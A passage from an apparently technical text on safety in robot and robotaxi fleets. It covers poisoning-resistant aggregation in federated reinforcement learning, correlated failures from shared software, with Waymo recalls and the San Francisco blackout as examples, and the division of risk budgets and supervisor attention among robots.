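A malicious agent can do more damage than a broken one because it can choose its reports to mislead. *ProDiGy*, a 2025 paper on federated learning in general, assumes that malicious agents can see the honest agents' updates, know how the server combines them and plan a joint attack, but that they make up less than half of all agents.

In *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023), malicious agents alter their local observations, such as rewards, and train on the false data. The policy they send in comes from a normal training procedure, so they do not need to tamper with the messages themselves. The proposed defence gives each agent's policy credit according to its performance. If performance is measured by reward alone, a policy that earns more reward by breaking a rule would receive extra credit.

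Another defence is to replace the ordinary average with a method that extreme values cannot dominate. *Agentic Federated Learning* (2026) lists the median, the trimmed mean and Krum as common choices. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, and Krum selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours.

Suppose nine honest agents propose changes to one number in the policy, spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.2, and a tenth agent proposes −50. The average of all ten is −4.1, which moves the policy in the wrong direction. The median is still about 1, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest proposals.

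More careful attackers can still shift the median a little. If a share α of the agents all report very high values, the group's median rises to the point that a fraction 0.5/(1 − α) of the honest values fall below. The table gives the resulting error, in standard deviations of one honest agent's report, when the honest values follow a bell curve.

| Malicious share | Error in the median |
|---|---|
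| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.97 |
| 49% | 2.06 |

These errors do not shrink as the fleet grows if the malicious share stays the same. With 100 agents, one in ten of them malicious, the attack shifts the median by about as much as random noise does. With 10,000 agents, the noise is ten times smaller, but the shift is unchanged. The errors are proportional to the standard deviation of the honest agents' estimates, so they do shrink when each honest agent contributes more data.

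*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) shows that corrupted agents cause some unavoidable error in federated reinforcement learning, whatever method the server uses. It also gives an algorithm that nearly achieves this minimum error and keeps the statistical benefit of pooling among the honest agents. The guarantee covers estimates of future reward, so a designer would have to apply the algorithm to estimates of cost as well to protect a safety limit in the same way.

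Robust averaging cannot be applied directly to the three robot fleets, because they pool whole episodes instead of updates from each robot. Their learners would first have to compute a separate update for each robot. Robust averaging would not help with the cracked phones either, because if every operator misses the same damage, the false labels are in the majority and a median preserves them.

### When one mistake warns the others

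Shared data can also prevent violations. In the earlier example of the wet metal ramp, one reported fall can protect every robot that arrives later.

Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, prove such a result for expected reward. Earlier theory for federated Q-learning required every agent to try every action in every situation. They show that it is enough for the agents to cover every combination of action and situation between them, so agents with different experience can fill in one another's gaps.

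The benefit depends on how the fleet combines its robots' estimates. Suppose 100 robots start with an estimated value of 1 for crossing the ramp, and the only one to try it learns that the value is 0. An equal average gives 0.99, because the other 99 robots still have their starting estimate. Woo and colleagues give more weight to agents that have tried an action more often, which here lowers the estimate to almost 0. With these weights, their bound on the data needed is up to 100 times smaller when only one agent in 100 has the relevant experience.

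The 96-robot project provides some evidence from physical robots that one robot's failures can help others. When Chao Yu and colleagues turned off the search that uses failures to find relevant successes, in a test with 16 robots, the success rate after training fell from 86.7 to 64.2 per cent. The search can help only if some robot has already succeeded in a similar situation, so if every robot falls on the ramp, it has no safe crossing to find.

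Defences against false reports can mishandle a true warning from a single robot. If only one of 100 robots has tried a ramp, and it fell, a median over all 100 would ignore its report because the other 99 differ. Weighting reports by experience would rely almost completely on that robot, even if its sensor were broken. Counting only robots that have tried the ramp is better, but no formula can tell whether a single report is true or false. At least three robots must have tried the ramp before a majority can outvote one false report.

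A false report of safety can do more harm than a false report of danger, so a fleet could treat the two kinds of report differently. One report of a fall might close the ramp to every robot immediately, while reopening it would require several safe crossings by different robots. If each robot wrongly reports a safe crossing one time in 100, and their errors are independent, three robots will all do so one time in a million. If the three have the same faulty sensor, their errors are not independent, and their reports might provide no more evidence than one.

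If the operator closes a route after every report, and each of 1,000 robots raises a false alarm once in 100 days, the fleet needlessly loses ten routes a day. A malicious robot could also shut down the service with false reports. The operator therefore needs to check warnings, preferably with a person or a test vehicle. If two more robots have to try the ramp instead, a true warning may lead to two more falls, compared with up to 99 if the fleet ignores it.

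## What happens when every agent runs the same software?

Every vehicle that installs a shared program also gets the program's faults, which can stay hidden for months until something triggers them. The damage on any day depends on how many vehicles encounter the trigger at once.

### The same average, with a much worse day

The earlier fleet of 1,000 delivery vehicles averages 0.1 violations a day whether they fail separately or together, but the variance, which measures how widely the daily count swings around that average, is very different. If each of N vehicles has a daily chance p of a violation (here 1 in 10,000) and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then

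variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent vehicles. The rest comes from pairs of vehicles, since each of the N has N − 1 others that may fail with it.

When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second vehicle fails on a day when a first one does. (The exact chance is p + ρ(1 − p).) With ρ at 0.01, when one vehicle fails, about ten others fail the same day on average. Even a correlation this small therefore multiplies the variance by 11.

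One way to produce such a correlation is a common-cause failure that disables the whole fleet. Suppose part of each vehicle's risk comes from a fault of this kind and the rest is its own. The correlation is then about equal to the shared part:

| Share of risk from the common fault | Expected violations a day | Chance of at least one | Standard deviation | All 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.3 | Practically never |
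| 1% | 0.1 | 9.4% | 1.0 | Once in 2,700 years |
| 10% | 0.1 | 8.6% | 3.2 | Once in 270 years |
| 50% | 0.1 | 4.9% | 7.1 | Once in 55 years |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.01% | 10 | Once in 27 years |

Every row meets a fleet budget of 0.1 expected violations a day. If the operator instead limited the chance of at least one violation to 1 per cent, only the fleet that loses all its vehicles at once would pass.

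A limit on the size of the worst event can distinguish these fleets. Suppose the operator requires that the chance of losing more than ten vehicles in one day be at most one in a million. The independent fleet passes easily, the fleet with a 1 per cent share just passes, and the others fail. The designer must therefore ensure that at most 1 per cent of each vehicle's risk comes from faults that hit the whole fleet. The limit on the average is still necessary, because a fleet that lost nine vehicles every day would also pass the size test.

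Limiting the variance would not have the same effect. A fleet of 100 groups of ten vehicles, where each group always fails together, has the same variance in daily failures as a fleet in which 0.9 per cent of each vehicle's risk comes from a fault that stops all 1,000. On a bad day the first fleet usually loses ten vehicles, while the second can lose all 1,000.

Operators also cannot rely on past records. The fleet in the last row has a 69 per cent chance of going ten years without a violation, while the independent fleet would have about 365 over the same period. The most dangerous fleet in the table would therefore probably look the safest on its record. Operators have to limit the size of the worst event through design, by restricting how many vehicles share a program, a trigger or a source of help.

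### Thirteen entries and 3,871 defective vehicles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its vehicles twice in 2026 over their behaviour on freeways. In the United States, a company must report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if the repair is only a software update.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the events behind the June recall of 3,871 vehicles. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software failed to recognise the work zones, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or did both.

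Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect, although there was only one entry for every 298 vehicles, 13 in all. With software, that rate mainly reflects how often the fleet met that kind of closure, whereas a similar rate of failures from a bad batch of brake parts might mean that most vehicles were sound. Another car running the same program would probably have done much the same in the same place, so Waymo recalled every vehicle that could drive on freeways without a human driver, and no others.

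The dates also suggest a common cause, since 12 of the 13 entries happened on two days. If the 13 had fallen at random over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the chance of seven or more on one day would have been about one in two million. That figure is rough, because Waymo also considered other events that it did not list, and clusters are more likely to be noticed. Even so, several cars probably came to the same closures and reacted in the same way, rather than making the same mistake independently.

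The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. That is about one incident per 16,000 vehicle-days, close to the rate of the imaginary delivery fleet. The rate per day of freeway use was higher, since not every car used a freeway every day.

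California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The company was still working on a permanent remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### When hundreds of cars ask for help

In the freeway cases, only the cars that reached a closure went wrong, but a power cut can affect hundreds of cars at once.

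On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation blacked out about a third of San Francisco, including its traffic signals. City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 robotaxi stoppages of at least two minutes, as Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some cars may have stopped more than once, so the number of cars was probably smaller. Some of the stoppages held up fire engines and buses.

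The cars did have a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes also sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

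A few people can remotely assist a large fleet if requests arrive separately. Suppose a fleet makes 100 requests an hour and each takes 30 seconds. Five people can handle 600 an hour, so a car rarely waits. But if a power cut makes 300 cars request help at the same moment, the last one waits half an hour, and the waiting cars block the streets even though requesting help was the cautious choice for each of them.

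A staff that can handle many times the average number of requests may thus still be far too small when a common trigger makes many agents send requests at once. The shortage can also affect people outside the fleet. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge had delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority.

According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars before others could move. Freeing them in the right order is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat every car as a separate case.

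During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo also planned a fleet-wide update so that cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer confirmation requests would shorten the queue. But a confirmation check lets a person catch a wrong decision, and without it the cars could repeat a mistake in the new rule at every dark junction in the city.

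A similar mass stoppage took place in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. More than 100 robotaxis stopped working at about the same time, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), an article on the website Oddity Central that cites the city's traffic police. Some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes, either because they could not open the doors or because they were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. All the cars belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service.

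The cause was still unclear when the article appeared nine days later. It could have been the cars' software, a central server or the network connection, and each would need a different fix. But it is not plausible that more than 100 separate breakdowns happened together by chance.

Cars can also fail together without any software fault. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Cars with similar batteries that sit in the same traffic jam can run low at about the same time, and they then need the same chargers and tow trucks.

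### One repair for every vehicle

The main advantage of shared software is that one correction can reach every vehicle. Waymo began installing its freeway repair on June 16 and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by June 29. It owned all the cars, so it did not have to persuade owners to visit a dealer. A second November recall concerned how the cars responded to police directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished updating the software about two weeks before it filed that recall.

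A large fleet also finds faults sooner, though it pays more for every day of delay. Suppose one vehicle meets a dangerous trigger every 10,000 vehicle-days, and engineers need 14 days to repair the fault after the first violation:

| Vehicles | Average time to first violation | Further violations before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 days | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 14 |

If the operator can keep every vehicle away from the trigger immediately after the first violation, neither fleet has another. Waymo used this approach when it restricted freeway driving after the May events, about four weeks before the new software was ready. The approach reduces service, and it works only if the vehicles have somewhere safe to go, so it is less useful in a blackout, where a stopped car is itself the problem.

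Repairs can also fail. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered closed lanes.

Waymo had a similar problem with school buses, which drivers must not pass while children are getting on or off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release, which was supposed to remove the fault. According to Claims Journal, most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, so in November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether it had failed.

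### Updating a few vehicles first

In a staged update, the operator installs new software on a small part of the fleet and watches how it performs before updating the rest. If 100 of the 1,000 delivery vehicles run the new program, a fault in it can disable at most 100 vehicles. This limit on the worst event the program can cause lasts only until the other 900 vehicles receive the update.

Like the scouts on the ramps, a small trial group can easily miss rare faults. Two weeks with 100 vehicles give 1,400 vehicle-days:

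| New fault | Chance that the trial reveals it |
|---|---|
| One violation per 1,000 vehicle-days | 75% |
| One violation per 10,000 vehicle-days | 13% |
| Appears only in a city-wide blackout, about once a year | 4% |

A longer trial helps with the first two kinds of fault, but the next blackout could be years away, so engineers have to simulate such events with hundreds of cars and a realistic number of remote staff. Testing one simulated car at a dark junction would have missed much of what went wrong in San Francisco, because the trouble came from the queue of requests for remote help.

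Staging is harder to justify when the update repairs a fault that is already causing harm. If the old program causes one violation a day across 1,000 vehicles, leaving it on 900 of them for another two weeks allows about 13 more. Releasing the repair to every vehicle at once would prevent these if the repair works, but might cause something worse if it doesn't. An operator can avoid most of this dilemma by restricting the dangerous activity first and then staging the repair. Waymo's June timetable followed this order, with restrictions from May, new software from 16 June, and a gradual return to freeways from 25 June.

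Another precaution is to keep the old program ready for use. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had withdrawn its stop arm. Waymo removed the affected software in a release 44 days later. Restoring the program used before the 20 August release might have been quicker, but it would also have undone any safety improvements in that release.

### Different programs in one fleet

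Staging gives the fleet two programs for a few weeks. An operator could also keep several permanently, so that no single fault reaches every vehicle. Suppose each program has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of a fault that disables every vehicle running it, and the programs fail independently:

| Programs in the fleet | Vehicles lost in a typical event | Average time between events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 27 years |
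| 2 | 500 | 14 years |
| 4 | 250 | 7 years |
| 10 | 100 | 2.7 years |

The expected number of failures is the same in every row, so diversity helps only if one large failure does more harm than several small ones. For example, if tow crews can clear 100 cars an hour, a failure of 1,000 cars blocks the streets for 5,000 car-hours in total. Ten separate failures of 100 cars block them for only 500.

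The problem is assuming that the programs fail independently. Waymo's fleet includes the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system, and both had the fault behind the November freeway recall. Both also appear in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), on an earlier recall of 3,791 vehicles. These recalls show that a different version number isn't evidence that two programs will fail independently. They aren't a fair test of programs deliberately written separately, though, because two generations from one company probably share code, data and ideas about what a road looks like.

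If two programs share half of their dangerous faults, all 1,000 vehicles still fail together once in 55 years, only half as often as with a single program. Using two programs also means engineers have to write and test every repair twice. Each program runs on only 500 vehicles, so gathering the same experience with it takes twice as long. If the divided effort makes both programs worse, the average number of violations goes up.

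Using different programs would also have helped little in San Francisco if both had sent their questions to the same remote staff. For a trigger like that, reserving some staff for emergencies or limiting how many cars may be in one district at a time is probably cheaper than writing a second driving system.

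## How can one risk budget be divided among robots?

Even when a fleet's robots fail separately, the designer has to decide how much risk each robot may take. Giving every robot an equal share is simple and safe, but some robots can do far more than others with a little extra risk.

A limit Δ on the probability of any violation in the whole fleet is called a joint chance constraint. It is hard to check directly while planning, so designers use the union bound to replace it with a separate limit δ_i for each possible violation, where

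δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_n ≤ Δ.

Each δ_i can belong to a robot, a moment or a hazard, and risk allocation is the choice of their sizes.

### Why an equal split wastes risk

*Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2009) gives the example of a racing driver who wants to finish quickly while keeping the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1 per cent. Driving close to the wall saves a lot of time at a corner and almost none on a straight, so a good driver takes most of the risk at the corner. Splitting the risk equally would waste some of it on the straight and force the driver to leave a needlessly wide margin at the corner.

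Some of the waste comes from counting too many constraints. In a plan with ten time steps and five rectangular obstacles, counting every side of every obstacle at every step gives 200 constraints, so a risk limit of 1 per cent leaves 0.005 per cent for each. But a vehicle is clear of a rectangle as soon as it is beyond any one of the four sides. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, 2021) proves that the planner can therefore enforce just one side per obstacle and step. That leaves 50 constraints with 0.02 per cent each. With Gaussian errors, the safety margin falls from 3.89 to 3.54 standard deviations, even though the risk is still split equally.

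### Moving unused risk to where it helps

A planner can find the rest of the waste by checking which safety margins its path actually touches. The algorithm that Ono and Williams proposed in *Iterative Risk Allocation* (2008) does this for a single vehicle:

1. Divide Δ equally among the constraints.
2. Turn each share into a safety margin, and plan the cheapest path that respects all the margins.
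3. Find the constraints whose margins the path touches. These are active. Wherever the path leaves a gap, the constraint is inactive, and the real risk there is smaller than its share.
4. Reduce the share of each inactive constraint part of the way towards the real risk. The current path still respects the new margins.
5. Give the freed risk to the active constraints, which narrows their margins, and plan again.
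6. Stop when every constraint is active, when every constraint is inactive, or when the path no longer improves.

Suppose a delivery robot may hit a kerb with a probability of at most 0.1 per cent on a trip through a wide street and a narrow alley. In the street, its best path stays well away from the kerb, with a real risk of only 0.001 per cent. In the alley, the path touches the margin. If step 4 goes halfway to the real risk each time, the shares change as follows:

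| Round | Street | Alley |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050% | 0.050% |
| 2 | 0.026% | 0.075% |
| 3 | 0.013% | 0.087% |
| 4 | 0.007% | 0.093% |
| Eventually | 0.001% | 0.099% |

The alley's share nearly doubles while the total stays at 0.1 per cent. No round can make the plan worse, because the old path is still available after every change. The planner can therefore stop early and still have a usable plan.

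In simulations, the algorithm ran much faster than Particle Control, which plans against many sampled disturbances. It also lost much less performance than an older method with very conservative bounds. *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) used an earlier version to plan the depth of an underwater vehicle.

The algorithm moves only risk that a constraint isn't using, so it stops when every constraint is active, even though a different split might be better. This is a serious limitation for a fleet, where every robot may be able to use its whole share but some gain much more from it than others.

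### Three robots and a market for risk

Suppose three delivery robots share a risk budget of 0.3 per cent per day. Robot A spends most of its round in a busy car park, where caution slows it a lot, while B and C use quiet paths. Each doubling of a robot's own permitted risk lets A finish 8 minutes sooner, but B or C only 1 minute sooner.

| Robot | Equal split | Best split | Change in daily round |
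|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10% | 0.24% | 10.1 minutes shorter |
| B | 0.10% | 0.03% | 1.7 minutes longer |
| C | 0.10% | 0.03% | 1.7 minutes longer |
| Fleet | 0.30% | 0.30% | 6.6 minutes shorter |

From an equal split, moving 0.01 percentage points from B to A saves A about 1.1 minutes and adds about 0.15 minutes to B's time. Such transfers keep saving time overall until A has 80 per cent of the budget. The iterative algorithm would not make any of them, because all three robots already use their full shares.

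The fleet could also use the better split to become safer instead of faster. If A, B and C shared the risk 8:1:1 as before, a budget of 0.19 per cent would give the same total time as an equal split of 0.3 per cent.

Ono and Williams find the best split by treating risk as a good that robots buy. In their example, a water tanker and a reconnaissance aircraft fight a forest fire, and losing either ends the mission. Both work better at low altitude, where flying is riskier, but the tanker gains more from flying low, so it should get more of the risk budget.

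A central program announces a price p for risk. Each robot i then chooses the amount δ_i that minimises

J_i(δ_i) + p × δ_i,

where J_i is its own cost, here the length of its round in minutes. No money changes hands. The price only makes each robot compare its own gain with what others could do with the same risk. If the robots request more than Δ in total, the central program raises the price, and if they request less, it lowers the price. For the three robots, with the price in minutes per 0.01 percentage points, this gives:

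| Price | A | B | C | Total | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.115% | 0.014% | 0.014% | 0.144% | Lower the price |
| 0.25 | 0.462% | 0.058% | 0.058% | 0.577% | Raise the price |
| 0.48 | 0.240% | 0.030% | 0.030% | 0.300% | Stop |

At the final price, a little more risk would be worth the same to every robot, so no further transfer can shorten the total time. The robots have to reveal only how much risk they want at each price, not their routes or cost functions. Each robot can then divide its share among its own hazards. An illustration in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement* (Ono and Williams, 2009) splits a limit of 0.1 per cent into 0.08 per cent for one agent and 0.02 per cent for the other, and each agent then divides its share among three constraints.

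Economists have long known that simple price adjustments can converge slowly or not at all. Ono and Williams instead use Brent's method, a standard numerical technique for finding where a curve crosses zero. The table gives average planning times in seconds over ten runs with random constraints:

| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market with Brent's method | 6.4 | 18.1 | 37.5 |
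| One central planner | 13.9 | 63.8 | 318.5 |
| Market with simple price steps | 80.6 | 540.5 | 797.8 |

When the number of agents rose from two to eight, the central planner's computing time grew 23-fold and the faster market's grew sixfold. The agents calculated in parallel, and the times exclude communication delays. Results for eight agents also may not extend to a fleet of a thousand.

*Decentralized Chance-constrained Finite-horizon Optimal Control* (Ono and Williams, 2010) proves that its market formulation has an optimal solution and that its algorithm can find it. The search for a price relies on the demand for risk changing smoothly with price, but around obstacles it can jump. If a robot needs a 0.2 per cent risk to use a short cut and gains nothing from less, it requests either 0.2 per cent or none. There may then be no price at which the robots' requests add up to the budget.

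The car park example is deliberately lopsided. With Gaussian position errors, raising A's limit from 0.10 to 0.24 per cent narrows its margin only from 3.09 to 2.82 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is 10 centimetres, the margin shrinks by less than 3 centimetres. That matters if it lets the robot through a gap, but makes hardly any difference in an open square.

The best split for the fleet can also be unfair to the people around one robot. Anyone in the car park faces 2.4 times the risk they would under the equal split. To limit this, the designer can cap each robot's share of the risk budget. With a cap of 0.15 per cent, B and C get 0.075 per cent each, and the fleet keeps 3.8 of the 6.6 minutes.

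Sharing one budget among different kinds of failure is harder to justify, because the market would count a damaged parcel and an injured pedestrian as equally bad. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2013) describes a planner that lets users set a separate limit for each kind of failure. In its example of a small passenger aircraft, the chance of failing to complete the requested route must stay below 1 per cent, and the chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone below 0.0001 per cent.

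### When robots can hit one another

The market assumes that a robot's risk depends only on its own choices. At a road junction, the danger of a left turn depends on whether another car is crossing, so a car cannot calculate how much risk it needs without knowing what the other cars will do.

*Multi-Agent Chance-Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path with Application to Risk-Aware Intelligent Intersection* (Khonji, Alyassi and colleagues, 2022) attaches risk to the points where paths cross. Each self-driving car sends its intended direction to a controller at the junction. For every crossing point, the controller looks up the chance of a collision under each combination of actions, such as one car waiting while another turns. It then chooses actions for all the cars together so that the chances of collision add up to less than the risk budget Δ. A car that passes several crossing points must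 have the same action at all of them.

Working through one crossing point at a time keeps the problem manageable. Sixteen cars with two actions each have 65,536 joint actions at a single step, but two cars that share a crossing point have only four. Any error from adding up the risks at each point is on the safe side. The sum can slightly overstate the total risk, because two different pairs of cars could collide during the same plan.

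Khonji and colleagues compared their planner with a first-come, first-served controller in more than 300 simulations of a four-way junction. The table shows vehicles per minute when each car could either go or wait and each plan covered one second:

| Risk limit | First come, first served | Joint planner | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 82 | 110 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 82 | 112 | 37% |
| 1% | 82 | 156 | 90% |
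| 5% | 83 | 161 | 94% |
| 15% | 83 | 162 | 95% |

The first-come controller applied the limit to each car's action separately, so its total risk could exceed Δ. The joint planner thus let more cars through under a stricter limit. Its best result with longer plans was 166 vehicles against 83, exactly double. (The paper's abstract describes this as an improvement of up to 200 per cent, but doubling is an increase of 100 per cent.)

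The risk limits are much looser than they look, because the controller makes a new plan every second, each with a full budget. If it used the full budget every time, a limit of 1 per cent would permit a collision every 100 seconds on average, and a limit of 0.01 per cent would permit one about every three hours. These are the rates the limits allow, not rates observed in the simulations. But the near-doubling of traffic came at limits no city would accept, and the gain at the strictest limit was about a third.

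Extending the plan to two and then three seconds at the 0.01 per cent limit cut traffic from 110 vehicles a minute to 106 and then 95. Khonji and colleagues attribute this kind of drop to the same Δ having to cover a longer period. Longer plans also take longer to compute. With 16 cars and two actions, a four-step plan took about 0.7 seconds and a five-step plan 2.3 seconds, which is too slow for a controller that needs a new plan every second.

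Maximising traffic can also leave one vehicle waiting indefinitely. In another simulation, a car trying to turn left across a steady stream of traffic never got to go. When Khonji and colleagues added a reward that grew with waiting time, the car entered the junction after ten rounds of planning.

### Changing the split during the task

The right split may change with conditions, so a planner can also divide the risk again as it goes. In an April 2026 paper, Barbosa and Löfberg do this for a single simulated vehicle. At every step, their controller plans the next ten steps and divides a total risk of up to 15 per cent among them. It also picks one of 125 prepared rules for correcting disturbances. The two choices are linked, because a rule with stronger corrections needs less margin for the same risk but requires more control effort.

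The designer can also penalize risk, much as in the market. The vehicle took a short path close to an obstacle when the penalty was low, and a longer path farther from it when the penalty was ten times higher.

With an obstacle present, the fastest version of the method needed 0.35 seconds per plan on average, while a search through all the correction rules needed 224 seconds. If the model's time step of 0.1 is in seconds, even the fastest version is too slow for real-time control. Barbosa and Löfberg did not compare their controller with one that used a fixed split, so the experiment shows that reallocation can be computed quickly, but not how much it improves performance. They also do not guarantee that following one plan always leaves a feasible plan for the next step.

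Like the junction controller, this controller starts every plan with a full budget, but a fleet with a daily limit has to keep track of the risk it has already taken. Suppose robot A has crossed the car park at a risk of 0.24 per cent and nothing went wrong. The fleet still cannot give that 0.24 per cent to B and C. If it did so every day, the chance of a violation on any given day would be about 0.54 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

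Online reallocation can reassign risk that a robot was allotted but never took. If the car park closes before A sets out, the fleet can divide A's share between B and C, which raises each of their limits from 0.03 to 0.15 per cent and shortens each round by 2.3 minutes. The fleet can't reassign risk that a robot has already taken, even if nothing went wrong.

### Human attention as a second budget

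Remote supervisors can lower a robot's risk, so their time also has to be divided among the fleet. In the three-robot example, suppose a supervisor can halve one robot's risk at any given speed. Watching A then saves 8 minutes and watching B saves only 1, so the supervisor should watch A. Unlike unused risk budget, unused supervision time cannot be saved for later.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors, which were fully trained programs. The robots learned to walk on two legs, walk on four, or turn a cube in a robotic hand. A robot that fell or dropped its cube stayed idle until a supervisor spent five time steps resetting it. Supervisors could also take control of a working robot, and the shared policy then learned to imitate them.

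At every step, a priority rule ranks the robots, and free supervisors go to those at the top. Hoque and colleagues' own rule, C.U.R., ranks robots in this order:

- robots that have already violated a constraint and need a reset
- robots whose policy is uncertain, because several networks trained on different parts of the data disagree about what to do
- robots that a safety critic expects to violate a constraint soon

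Early in training, the rule assigns no supervisors to robots that have already failed, for the first 1,000 of 10,000 steps on the two-legged task and the first 2,500 on the cube task. A robot with a poor policy would probably fail again soon after a reset, so the supervisors instead demonstrate the task on a smaller number of robots.

Hoque and colleagues measure the return on human effort, which is the number of completed tasks divided by the supervisors' time, multiplied by the ratio of supervisors to robots. C.U.R. achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the other rules. The measure does not subtract violations, so a higher return does not imply an equal gain in safety.

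A separate test shows how good the trained policies were. The robots ran for another 10,000 steps with supervisors who only performed resets:

| Help during training | Two-legged walks completed | Falls | Cube tasks completed | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in advance only | 0 | 11,925 | 70 | 523 |
| Random priority | 746 | 340 | 7,360 | 2,954 |
| Most uncertain robots first | 618 | 570 | 3,032 | 1,765 |
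| C.U.R. | 771 | 289 | 6,033 | 2,344 |

Human help greatly improved walking, but C.U.R. did only slightly better than random priority. On the cube task, random priority led to more completed tasks and more drops. The robots trained only on advance demonstrations dropped the fewest cubes but completed hardly any tasks. Few violations can therefore mean that a fleet is achieving very little, so an operator should compare violations with the work done.

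Falls also take up supervisors' attention. If each reset takes five steps, the 11,925 falls in the first row would keep about six supervisors busy full time, while the 289 falls under C.U.R. would take about a seventh of one supervisor's time. In a training run with only one supervisor, robots failed faster than the supervisor could reset them. On the walking tasks, ten supervisors gave the highest return on effort, and 50 supervisors achieved little more than 25 did.

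Leaving failed robots idle is reasonable in a simulator or a fenced workshop, but a robotaxi can't be left in a traffic lane, where it blocks other people. A street fleet could get a similar benefit by starting with fewer vehicles, so that its supervisors have time to teach them.

Hoque and colleagues also tested four real robot arms pushing blocks, with two people supervising. C.U.R. was again ahead, but only by a small margin. This may be partly because people often choose between several equally good pushes, so a policy that learns from them looks uncertain even when it doesn't need help. The method assumes that people can instantly switch between robots and understand each situation, so real supervisors would probably get less done.

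### When nobody knows the risks yet

Both the market and the junction controller need information about how a robot's actions change its chance of a violation. Ono and Williams assume a known distribution of disturbances, and Khonji and colleagues estimate collision risks from many simulated drives. Exploring robots usually lack this information, since they try actions to find out what happens.

A planner that estimates the risk from data and treats the estimate as exact can still break its risk limit. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour give a simple example in which a vehicle must stay beyond an obstacle whose position follows a bell curve. The planner estimates the average position from samples and adds the usual margin. Half the time the estimate is too low and the margin is then too small, so the plan has a 50 per cent chance of breaking its risk limit, however many samples the planner has.

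More data makes the excess smaller. If the limit is 0.1 per cent and the estimated average is one standard error too low, the real risk is about 0.19 per cent with 25 samples and about 0.107 per cent with 2,500. To make the limit hold with high confidence, Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour widen the margin to cover errors in the estimated average and spread. This still assumes that the bell curve is the right shape.

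An unequal split can make a wrong estimate more harmful. If A's real risk is three times the planner's estimate, the fleet's total risk is 0.78 per cent under the best split and 0.5 per cent under the equal one. If the error concerns B instead, the unequal split does less harm, because B has so little of the budget. A designer should therefore be wary of giving the largest share to a robot in unfamiliar surroundings, even if it has the most to gain.

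The union bound can also make a plan too cautious, because it counts one lasting error again at every moment the planner checks. Reallocation can shift risk between these moments, but the limits must still add up to the same total. A planner can avoid the repeated counting by simulating whole trips and counting how many contain a violation, as de Nijs and colleagues did with their spending plans, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the simulator.

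Checking the limits on real robots takes far more data, and an unequal split increases the amount. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot is within its limit, an operator needs this many rounds without a violation:

| Robot | Equal split | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,995 | 1,247 |
| B | 2,995 | 9,984 |
| C | 2,995 | 9,984 |
| Total | 8,985 | 21,215 |

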